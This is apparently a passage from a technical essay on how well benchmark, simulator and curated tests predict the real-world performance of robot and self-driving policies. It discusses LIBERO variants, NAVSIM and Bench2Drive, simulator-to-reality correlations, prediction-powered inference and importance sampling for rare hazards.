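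Fei and colleagues found that the models were largely ignoring the instruction, so the small loss from rewording it is not reassuring. When the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success dropped significantly only on the longest tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models usually still went for the soup, and success fell almost to zero.

### Progress by late 2026

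*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of the policy ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 80.03% of attempts on the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus, without extra training on them.

The figures "below 30%" and 80% don't show a year's progress, because the first describes the most damaging kinds of change and the second is an average over all the altered tasks. Averaged over the seven kinds of change, the 2025 models' success rates range from 16% for OpenVLA to 73% for OpenVLA-OFT, so the best score rose from about 73% to 80%. Even this comparison is approximate, because Ma and colleagues gave equal weight to each altered task, and some kinds of change have more tasks than others.

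Progress on following new instructions looks larger. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, used trial and error in simulation to train a general-purpose model that reasons in words before each movement. The model succeeded in 57.4% of attempts on the part of LIBERO-PRO that tests unfamiliar tasks in familiar scenes, compared with 0.75% for π0.5. The π0.5 figure comes from earlier research, but small differences in procedure are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

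On the standard LIBERO tasks, however, the reasoning model succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with about 97% for π0.5. A buyer who looked only at the standard score would choose π0.5, even for a job that involved new instructions every day. The reasoning model's advantage also depends on the kind of change. Across four kinds of LIBERO-PRO test, including new tasks, it averaged 62.1%, compared with 53.3% for π0.5.

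Changes to the robot remain a serious problem. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same but changed 11 properties of the hardware and its setup, such as the camera's position, the table's height and the strength with which the arm carries out commands. Each property had five levels of severity, which for the camera's position ranged from a 5-degree shift around the workspace to a 50-degree one. They checked that each condition could be solved by one of the models or by a controller that had information about the change.

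| Severity | Success, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| No change | 93.2% |
| 1 | 91.4% |
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 76.7% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 5 | 50.9% |

Remounting the camera can hurt a learned policy's performance, though a small knock to it does little harm. At the middle level of severity, moving the camera reduced success to 44.8%, while noise in the arm's reported position had almost no effect.

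*LIBERO-RIG* also tests whether broader training helps, because it includes two models with the same design, one of which had trained on the changes in LIBERO-Plus. That training raised average success from 59.0% to 78.7% when the camera was moved, and from 70.1% to 86.7% when it was twisted. It made almost no difference when a calibration error sent each movement in a slightly wrong direction (67.3% without the training and 66.3% with it). LIBERO-Plus includes camera changes but no such calibration errors, so these results fit the earlier evidence that training on varied data helps mainly with the features that vary.

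### What a robustness score measures

Two models with identical scores on the standard tasks can perform differently when conditions change. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and distracting instructions. Two of them, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, each succeeded in exactly 95% of undisturbed attempts. With disturbances, one succeeded in 57.4% and the other in 49.7%.

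The models' identical 95% scores are partly a coincidence, because each comes from 200 attempts and has a margin of error of about three points either way. But the scores under disturbance come from 13,200 attempts per model on the same tasks, and a gap of nearly eight points would matter when choosing between them.

A model's robustness score also depends heavily on which changes the researchers chose. For example, several of these studies tested π0.5 and got very different results.

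| Test | π0.5's success |
|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO tasks | 97% |
| LIBERO-RIG, average over 11 kinds of hardware change | 85% |
| LIBERO-MOR, average over 22 kinds of disturbance | 63% |
| LIBERO-PRO, average over four kinds of change | 53% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% |

These figures do not estimate how often π0.5 would succeed in a real kitchen or warehouse, because they are not weighted by how often each change occurs there.

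Even results on the undisturbed tasks are not always comparable between studies. Fei and colleagues report 95.2% for the model UniVLA, while Chen and colleagues report 79%. Chen and colleagues stopped every attempt after 220 steps, which may explain part of the difference. Comparing models within a study, or one model before and after a change, is therefore safer than ranking models using figures from several studies.

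### Are the comparisons with people fair?

None of these robot studies tested people. Anyone could probably pick up a bottle that had moved a little to the left, but they would normally do so by hand, with two eyes and a lifetime of practice. A person operating the arm remotely, through a camera that had just been moved by 50 degrees, would probably struggle at first too. People wearing prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, also miss objects they reach for, but they usually correct their aim after a few dozen attempts, which the policies in these tests could not do.

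Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* that a machine may fail where a person succeeds because of constraints unrelated to what it has learned. A fair comparison should therefore give both the same constraints as far as possible. The Atari study did not fully do this, because its PPO policies saw the game in grey at 84 by 84 pixels, while people saw it in colour. When the player's boxer turned red, people saw an obvious new colour, but the policies saw only a different shade of grey, which may have been harder to tell apart from the rest of the picture. Testing people on the same grey pictures would show how much of the gap between people and policies comes from what each could see.

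People also start a game with knowledge that an untrained network lacks. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed the appearance and workings of a simple game so that players could no longer rely on what they already knew about things like ladders, keys or enemies. People then needed more than 20 minutes to finish, up from about two. Everyone who plays Freeway already knows that a stationary car is less dangerous than a moving one, but a policy that has only seen moving cars has had no chance to learn this, even in 39 days of play. "Easier" in the Atari study therefore means easier for someone with human experience.

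People and networks did not have the same evidence, so we should not conclude that people learn better from the same evidence. That difference matters much less for predicting behaviour after deployment. A licensing authority wants to know what the driver will do on the road, and people use their experience of the world whenever they drive. If a network fails because it lacks that experience or because its cameras are poor, it will fail in service for the same reason, unless engineers fix the problem first.

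Comparisons can also be unfair to the policies. The Atari researchers excluded participants who had clearly stopped playing, had technical problems or did not complete every phase. This makes sense in a study of how people adapt, but it leaves out inattention, which matters a lot on the road. A driving network doesn't get bored, drink or look at a phone, as human drivers do. Tiredness may also explain part of people's decline in Ms. Pac-Man, because most players' scores had started to slip before the maze changed.

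Like networks, people can rely on misleading cues, although the cues may differ. A learner driver who memorised the test route could pass without being able to drive well elsewhere, and students can pass an exam by memorising answers they don't understand.

### A different order of difficulty

In the Atari study, altering a game often moved people's and policies' scores in opposite directions, which suggests that the changes did not simply make the games easier or harder for everyone. PPO outscored people in 12 of the 15 original games, but people outscored PPO in 12 of the altered ones and were practically level with it in Boxing. No single ranking of the games from easy to hard could fit both people and PPO. Differences in eyesight and experience may explain why the rankings differ, but an examiner who used the human ranking to choose test cases for PPO would still have chosen badly.

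The robot policy OpenVLA-OFT is another example. It completed most tasks with no instruction, but its success fell almost to zero in LIBERO-MOR when the researchers added distracting text to the instruction. A person would find the added text a nuisance but wouldn't know what to do without an instruction. These results come from separate studies with different procedures, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the order of difficulty clearly differs from a person's. Not all policies show this pattern, since five of the seven models in LIBERO-MOR kept most of their success when the distraction was mild.

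Better models and broader training have narrowed the gap for some changes, especially moved cameras and new instructions in familiar scenes. They have helped much less with calibration errors. Go programs also remained vulnerable to newly trained adversaries even after researchers had trained the programs against earlier ones. A driving instructor would probably take a pupil who drives well in town onto a motorway next, but a more revealing test for a network might be to repeat the same streets with the camera remounted at a slightly different angle.

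## How well do offline and simulated tests predict real-world performance?

Developers do most of their testing on recordings and in simulators, because driving the same streets again with a remounted camera takes a car, a safety driver and a lot of time. Open-loop tests need the fewest resources. They compare the policy's choices with recorded ones. If a human driver turned the wheel two degrees to the left, the test measures how close the policy's choice is to that. It then moves on to the next recorded moment, whatever the policy chose. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it encounters next, so the test needs a simulator or a real vehicle or robot.

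### How small errors build up

An open-loop test doesn't show how a driving policy's errors compound, because it puts the policy back in the human driver's position at every step. On the road, a policy that copies human drivers might steer slightly too far towards the kerb. Human drivers rarely get that close, so the recordings it learned from contain few examples of what to do there. That makes a second mistake more likely, which would take the policy further from the situations in the recordings. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving systems, describes how such errors can compound until the car leaves its route or crashes.

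In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much this can hurt performance. Let e be the chance that the policy disagrees with the human driver at any one decision on the recorded drives, and let T be the number of decisions in a drive. Each decision made while the car is off course adds 1 to the drive's penalty.

Until the policy makes a mistake, it is in situations that the human driver would also have reached, so its chance of making a first mistake at any particular decision is at most e. After a first mistake at decision t, the recordings provide no evidence about what it will do. In the worst case, the car stays off course for that decision and all the later ones, which is T − t + 1 decisions. Adding up the possibilities gives

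expected cost ≤ e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e × T(T + 1)/2.

This assumes that mistakes are equally likely throughout the drive. If they are concentrated at the start, the cost can be as high as eT², Ross and Bagnell's bound. In either case, doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the possible cost, because a longer drive has more chances for a mistake and more time left after each one.

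The table shows this for a policy that makes ten decisions a second and disagrees with human drivers once in 10,000 decisions. It gives the expected share of the drive spent off course, first if the policy never recovers from a mistake and then if it always recovers within a second.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Off course, never recovers | Off course, recovers in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
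| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 minute | 600 | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 40 minutes | 24,000 | 62% | 0.1% |

An open-loop test would show 99.99% agreement for every row and both columns. A tester can only find out which column applies by letting the policy make mistakes and watching what it does next.

Developers can train a policy to recover from its mistakes. Guan and colleagues describe ChauffeurNet, a driving network whose developers added artificial disturbances to its training data so that it would learn to get back on course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed letting the policy drive and asking an expert what to do in the situations it reaches. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little added loss, the policy's total loss under this method grows in proportion to eT instead of eT².

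Later theory gives a better worst-case bound even for policies trained only on recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider the chance δ that a policy departs from the human driver at least once in a whole drive. A policy that departs can get at most all T decisions wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is at most δT. If errors at different decisions were unrelated, δ could be nearly as large as eT, and the bound would again be about eT². But a network normally applies one rule throughout a drive, and a set of complete recorded drives can reveal a lot about that rule. They show that, for a fixed number of recorded drives, δ need not grow with the length of the drive, so the worst-case number of expected mistakes grows only in proportion to T.

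This result requires the human driver to follow a consistent rule that the network could represent. The network must also train with a standard measure of error that penalises it for giving the human's action a low probability. These conditions concern what training can achieve, so a tester who knows only the average error per decision can still rely only on the eT² bound.

### From recordings to simulated driving

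The usual open-loop score for a driving policy is the average distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this score with closed-loop results for seven driving systems. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst closed-loop score. The study reports a rank correlation of -0.36 between error and closed-loop score, whereas a useful error measure should come close to -1. The seven pairs of results it lists give only about -0.14, but with so few systems neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

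One reason is that this score treats all departures from the human's path alike, whether they lead into an empty lane or into a cyclist. A policy can also score well without using any information about the road. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration achieved some of the best open-loop scores of its time.

NAVSIM, a newer test, still uses recordings of real driving but scores the consequences of the planned path. A policy plans four seconds of driving, and the test checks where that would take the car while the other traffic follows its recorded paths. Its total score is

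score = C × D × (5H + 2M + 5P)/12,

where C measures the avoidance of collisions that are the car's fault, D whether it stays on the drivable area, H whether it keeps a safe time gap, M comfort and P progress along the route. A crash makes C zero, and the total for that situation is then zero too.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight systems that developers had tested in both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. A route's Bench2Drive score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

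| System | NAVSIM total | NAVSIM collision measure | NAVSIM progress measure | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
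| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

To compute a rank correlation, let d be the difference between a system's positions in the two rankings and n the number of systems. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rank the eight systems similarly, with a Spearman correlation (ρ) of about 0.90. They order 25 of the 28 pairs of systems the same way. SafeDrive moves the most, from third in NAVSIM to fifth in Bench2Drive. Four other systems move by one place, and three don't move. The squared rank differences sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504.

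That is much better than the older score, but the collision measure's correlation with the Bench2Drive score was only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. This doesn't show that NAVSIM fails to detect dangerous driving, because seven of the eight systems had nearly the same collision score, between 97.8 and 98.6. Without the eighth, SafeDrive, the correlation rises to about 0.67. The Bench2Drive score also measures overall driving, which depends heavily on finishing the route, rather than the number of collisions.

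Wang and colleagues think SafeDrive fell in the ranking because it drives too cautiously. In NAVSIM, the other cars follow their recordings whatever SafeDrive does, so keeping well away from them barely lowers its score. In closed-loop driving, a car that waits for a large gap may never get through a junction. Small delays can also grow if the car misses a green light and falls behind schedule.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers point to Bench2Drive's penalty for slow driving, but they describe the version of the test they used as reporting slow driving separately and allowing more time. They did not examine SafeDrive's individual drives to see where it lost points.

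Open-loop error may predict closed-loop failures more consistently among similar networks. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo on networks of one design, in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell. A developer comparing different sizes of one network may therefore be able to rely on an open-loop score that would mislead a buyer comparing different companies' systems.

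### Faults in the closed-loop test

Bench2Drive is itself a simulated test, so results that agree with it may not agree with real driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) also found that parts of Bench2Drive's procedure gave misleading results.

One problem is that Bench2Drive's default controller, the program that converts a policy's planned path into steering, sometimes ignores the path and steers straight towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios, this happened in more than half of all frames. The override was meant to steady the car on straight roads, but it can also correct a policy's mistakes or undo its attempt to swerve around an obstacle.

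The researchers removed this feature and tested two well-known systems again on ten routes.

| System | Default controller | Policy always steers |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| Car that ignores its sensors | 48.57 | not applicable |

The last row is a simple program that drives at 5 metres a second towards the next route point without sensing the road. Under the default controller, it scored within five points of both learned systems. UniAD's successful routes fell from three out of ten to none when it had to steer for itself, while VAD was almost unaffected. Ten routes are too few for a precise score, and Wang and colleagues estimate that repeated runs of one system on Bench2Drive differ by about five points. UniAD's score fell by nearly 34 points, far more than this variation.

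Another fault was that the next route point was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data but typically about 65 metres ahead in UniAD's tests. The test therefore included a distribution shift that its designers hadn't intended. Supplying the points as in training raised UniAD's score from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32.

These corrections can change which system looks better. In the published results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD scored 45.81 on the full set of routes and VAD scored 42.35. After correcting both faults, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues obtained 37.58 for UniAD and 46.18 for VAD. The 0.90 correlation with NAVSIM would still hold with UniAD's score corrected, because UniAD already ranked last of the eight systems. It is mostly unknown whether the same faults affected the other systems in that comparison, although SparseDriveV2 does not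 use the default controller.

Bench2Drive's comfort score was even worse. It measured the share of one-second segments in which the car moved smoothly, so a stationary car got a perfect score. Errors in units and sampling rates also made most normal driving count as uncomfortable. Across eight systems, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. When the researchers scored comfort by distance travelled, the correlation fell to 0.06.

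### Robot simulators and real robots

Robotics researchers can compare simulated results with real ones more easily, because a robot arm that drops a cup does little damage. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that act in the physical world, defines the simulation-to-reality gap as the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the physical robot. Several teams have measured this gap since 2025.

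Some simulated tests replace the usual simulator with a world model, a network that generates the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions. The Gemini Robotics team built one from Google's video generator Veo (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. A developer could therefore use the predictions to choose among versions of the policy, but not to tell how often the chosen version would succeed.

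In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a world model to reproduce RoboArena, a large collection of real robot trials. They started each generated video from the first camera images of a real trial, let the policy act for 30 seconds, and had a language model that accepts images score the result. Across eight policies and 4,186 videos, these scores had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the scores from the real trials.

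The scoring method affected the result. World models often go wrong when a robot touches something, and objects in the videos sometimes disintegrated or changed shape. A pass-or-fail score counts such a video as the policy's failure, so Jeon and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 that gives credit for progress before the video goes wrong. With pass-or-fail scoring, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. When the language model also judged success from the robot's wrist camera, where the generated images were least reliable, it fell to 0.862. These drops reflect small changes in the ranking, because with eight policies, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking already lowers the correlation to 0.976.

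The automatic judge also gave higher scores than people did, by about one point on average across about 100 videos, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 such judges on robot tasks in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Inflated scores matter less for ranking policies than for estimating their success rates.

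Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The policies' scores in these edited scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena results, which the researchers take as a sign that the method could assess robots before they go to such places. But nobody ran the policies in a real mine. The result shows that the world model ranks policies in much the same order whatever the background, which would be a fault if their ranking were different in real mines.

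### When the order holds and the level does not

Another approach is to rebuild a particular real scene in a conventional simulator. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically from a video of the scene. Across seven tasks, with up to five policies tested on each, the average correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.911.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
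|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

GR00T N1.6 ranked last in both the simulator and the real trials, and the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.883. But π0 succeeded in every real trial and only about a third of the simulated ones, so a buyer who took the simulated rate literally would have rejected it. π0 and π0.5 performed equally well in the real trials, but their simulated results differed by 30 points.

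Correlation can be high despite such large errors because it does not depend on the level of the scores. Halving every simulated success rate, or lowering them all by 20 points, would not change the correlation. Evaluators could correct for a constant error, but in this study the simulated rates ranged from 66 points too low to 20 points too high.

Ranawaka and colleagues also tested the same policies in PolaRiS, an earlier system that reconstructs real scenes in simulation. On six tasks, its correlations with the real results ranged from -0.40 to 0.82 and averaged about 0.31. They could not calculate a correlation for the seventh task because every policy scored zero in simulation. The comparison is unfavourable to PolaRiS because it comes from the developers of a rival system and omits a step that improves PolaRiS's correlations, in which each policy first trains briefly on data from the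 simulator.

That step matters because a simulator's errors can depend on how a policy was trained, as SimFoundry's own results show. The researchers trained versions of π0.5 on real demonstrations, simulated ones or both, then tested each version in simulation and in the real world.

| Training data for π0.5 | Storing a marker, simulated | Storing a marker, real | Throwing away trash, simulated | Throwing away trash, real |
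|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
| Simulated only | 60% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| Both | 60% | 92% | 60% | 96% |

On both tasks, the policy trained on simulated data scored higher in the simulator than the one trained on real data, but did much worse on the real robot. Part of the reason may be that the researchers chose the version of each policy with the best simulated result, which favours lucky scores. But a policy trained in a simulator has also learned from that simulator's images and physics, so its simulated score is a weaker predictor of how it will handle a real drawer. The correlation of 0.911 came from policies that weren't trained in the simulator. A high correlation for one group of policies therefore doesn't guarantee that the simulator will correctly rank a policy trained differently.

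### What a correlation over eight policies can show

Most of the studies above compare three to eight policies. A correlation across so few policies is very uncertain, even when each policy has had thousands of trials, because its sample size is the number of policies.

Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty by converting the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. They compute an interval for z and convert its ends back. The method assumes that the policies are a random sample from some larger group and that the scores follow a bell curve, so the results are only a guide. For an observed correlation of 0.9, it gives these 95% intervals.

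| Policies | Interval for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

With three policies, the formula divides by zero. Even if simulated and real scores were unrelated, three policies would show a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in seven, so the correlation of 0.883 for stacking dishes is almost no evidence by itself. SimFoundry's correlations were at least 0.81 on all seven tasks, which is better evidence, though the same few policies appear each time.

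The choice of policies also affects the correlation. Crash records leave out learners who fail the driving test, which makes the test look less predictive than it is. Simulator comparisons often have the opposite problem, because they include old or weak policies that any reasonable test would rank last. Removing the three weakest of the eight systems in NAVSIM and Bench2Drive leaves the sum of squared rank differences at 8 but lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.60. Five systems ranked at random would reach at least 0.60 about one time in six. A buyer is probably choosing among the best systems, for which the evidence is much weaker than the 0.90 suggests.

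The policies in a study are also rarely independent of one another. π0 and π0.5 come from the same developer, and the eight policies in the Veo study were versions of one system, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent policies would.

### A regularity in image classifiers

Image classifiers, networks that label photographs, provide evidence from many more models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for two widely used tests, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on one test and 11 to 14 on the other. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and their new scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones.

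Models scored about 1.1 points higher on the new ImageNet test for each extra point they scored on the old one. Researchers had worried that years of tuning against the same test photographs had produced models that were good only at those photographs, but in that case the newest models should have gained little on the new test. The new photographs seem to have been slightly harder for all the models.

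Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar patterns for larger shifts, including satellite images from later years and photographs of wild animals from new cameras. They fitted lines of the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the corresponding position on a bell curve. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. Suppose that b is 1 and a is -0.4. Models with 70%, 80% and 90% on the old test would then have about 55%, 67% and 81% on the new one. If the line holds, a developer who tests a few models under the new conditions can estimate how well another will do from its old score alone.

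Higher scores under familiar conditions don't always mean higher scores under new ones. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between the two for some artificial image distortions and for tissue samples from a new hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models that scored higher under familiar conditions did worse under new ones. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because the models they compared were too similar. One explanation is that relying on shortcuts can raise a model's score under familiar conditions and lower it elsewhere.

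A line through models with old scores from 50% to 90% could fit well overall, yet models with almost equal old scores could still have very different new scores. Those differences could be as large as the ones D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated photographs between networks that differed only in random seed. Image classifiers also handle each image separately, so these results don't include the build-up of errors that affects a driving policy.

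### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Evaluators can run some trials both in reality and in the simulator, measure the difference, and use it to correct the results of a much larger number of simulated trials. They don't have to assume that the simulator is accurate or that its errors are constant. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*.

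Suppose a warehouse robot makes 100 real attempts to pick up objects. The evaluators repeat each attempt in the simulator with the same object in the same position, then run 10,000 further simulated attempts on cases drawn at random from the same mix. The estimate of the real success rate is

estimate = average of the 10,000 simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the 100 matched cases.

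If the robot succeeds in 75 of the 100 real attempts and 65 of the matched simulated ones, its success rate is 10 percentage points higher in the real attempts. If it succeeds in 62% of the 10,000 other simulated attempts, the estimated real-world success rate is 62% plus 10 percentage points, or 72%. This estimate is lower than 75% because the simulated results suggest that the 100 matched cases were slightly easier than usual.

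The approximate 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(V₁/10,000 + V₂/100),

where V₁ is the variance of the simulated scores and V₂ is the variance of the differences in the matched cases. V₁ hardly matters because there are so many simulated trials. V₂ depends on how often the simulator gets individual cases wrong, as two versions of the example show.

| Outcome in the 100 matched cases | Simulator A | Simulator B |
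|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 64 | 60 |
| Failure in both | 24 | 20 |
| Success only in reality | 11 | 15 |
| Success only in simulation | 1 | 5 |
| Corrected estimate | 72% ± 6.6 points | 72% ± 8.6 points |

With only the 100 real attempts, the evaluators would estimate a success rate of 75% ± 8.5 points. Adding simulator A narrows the interval to what about 167 real attempts would give. Adding simulator B makes it very slightly wider, even though both simulators underestimate the success rate by the same amount on average.

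Evaluators can prevent most of that loss by giving the simulated results a weight between 0 and 1, with a lower weight for a poorer simulator. If simulated trials are practically free, the best weight reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. For example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, but a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by only 4%.

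This correlation is across individual cases for one policy, whereas the 0.9 correlations in the robot studies are across policies. A simulator can predict the success rates of several policies perfectly and still be useless for predicting individual failures, if a policy fails with different objects in simulation than in reality.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies this approach to robots with a method called SureSim. Its intervals estimate real performance and remain valid for small numbers of trials, where the approximation above can fail. In experiments with two kinds of policy for handling objects, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by a modest 20% to 25%, but it saved none when simulated and real outcomes were nearly unrelated.

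*Estimating Means of Bounded Random Variables by Betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2024) develops a way to construct intervals of this kind from a series of imaginary bets. To test the claim that a policy succeeds at most half the time, an evaluator starts with £1 and bets half of their current money on success in each trial, at even odds. A success multiplies the money by 1.5, and a failure halves it. If the claim is true, the evaluator cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. After eight successes in a row, the evaluator has £25.63 and can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

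An evaluator who had fixed the number of trials in advance would have needed only five successes. The extra three are needed because the evaluator may stop at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary interval. Evaluators can use simulated trials in the same way by betting on the corrected scores. They can then stop running real trials as soon as the interval is narrow enough, which happens sooner when the simulator is accurate.

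Like other guarantees from random trials, these apply only to the policy and mix of cases tested, so evaluators may need new matched trials if the warehouse starts stocking transparent bottles or the developer retrains the robot. The correction also can't reveal a failure that appears in neither the simulator nor the matched trials. Suppose a gripper fault that the simulator doesn't model makes the real robot crush one object in 2,000. There is about a 95% chance that it will crush nothing in 100 real attempts, and more simulated attempts won't reveal the fault.

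## When can a small, chosen set of tests stand for wider behaviour?

A hundred random attempts will probably miss a fault that makes a robot gripper crush one object in 2,000. Engineers who know what triggers the fault can instead create those conditions in every attempt. Such a test is curated, meaning that people or an algorithm chose its cases rather than drawing them at random from deployment. Most practical tests are curated, including a driving examiner's route.

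Choosing the cases can make a test much shorter, but evaluators then need information that links the results to the situations left out. They may know how often each chosen hazard occurs in deployment, or that the chosen cases reproduce the results of a larger test. Or they may know how earlier test-takers answered every question in a long exam, and use this to predict a new test-taker's score on the whole exam from a few answers.

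### Staging rare hazards more often than they occur

Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 miles of ordinary driving, and evaluators stage this once every 10 miles in a simulator. Because the hazard appears 1,000 times too often, they count each crash it causes as 0.001 of a crash. Over 10,000 simulated miles, the policy meets the hazard 1,000 times. If it crashes 5% of the time, its 50 crashes count as 0.05 crashes per 10,000 miles, or 5 per million miles, with a margin of error of about 1.4 either way. The evaluators would need about 10 million miles of ordinary driving to see 50 such crashes.

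Statisticians call this importance sampling. The general formula is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of [crash in xᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)],

where x₁, …, xₙ are the situations in the test, "crash" is 1 if the policy crashes and 0 if it doesn't, P(x) is how often a situation occurs in deployment and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. On average, a situation contributes in proportion to q(x) × P(x)/q(x), which is just P(x). The frequencies that the evaluators chose for the test cancel out. As with random sampling, the estimate is right on average for any policy, however strangely it drives.

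The evaluators do need to know P. If children run out once every 2,000 miles in the new city, the true rate is 25 crashes per million miles, five times the estimate. Running the test for longer would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Every situation in which the policy might crash must also have some chance of appearing in the test. The estimate leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to include, even if that hazard causes most of the crashes after deployment.

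Large weights cause a different problem. Suppose the test concentrates so heavily on staged hazards that ordinary lane changes appear at a hundredth of their natural rate. A crash during a lane change then counts as 100 crashes. A single one outweighs everything else in the test, but without any, the policy may look much safer than it is. The formula is still right on average over many repetitions, but that doesn't prevent a large error in a single test, and evaluators normally run the test only once.

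P can also depend on the policy's own driving. The figure of once in 10,000 miles may come from human drivers, who slow down or move over when they pass a row of vans. To allow for this, evaluators have to simulate whole journeys in traffic rather than one hazard at a time.

### The Mcity assessment

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. They used a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles. They gave Autoware a "driver licensing test" of chosen scenarios and a "driving intelligence test" in simulated traffic.

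The licensing test has 14 scenarios, which cover 71.5% of the types of crash that occur in urban driving. Each scenario contains 33 to 84 cases. To choose cases in which another car cuts in, for example, the researchers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset. They calculated how hard the car behind would have to brake in each possible case and compared this with how hard people brake. They left out cases that required almost no reaction or in which a crash was unavoidable, and chose more hard cases than easy ones from the rest. Autoware faced each case three times. It failed a case if any run ended in a crash, and it failed a scenario if it failed any case.

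| Scenario | Cases passed | Cases failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses away from a crosswalk | 7 | 26 |
| Autoware turns left at an intersection | 53 | 0 |
| Autoware goes straight on while another car turns left | 36 | 21 |
| Another car cuts in | 32 | 14 |
| Oncoming car drifts into Autoware's lane | 0 | 51 |
| All 14 scenarios | 499 | 224 |

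The paper reports 6 passes out of 14 scenarios in its abstract and results, but 8 in its introduction. The full results table lists 6 passes and 8 failures, so the introduction probably gives the number of failures by mistake.

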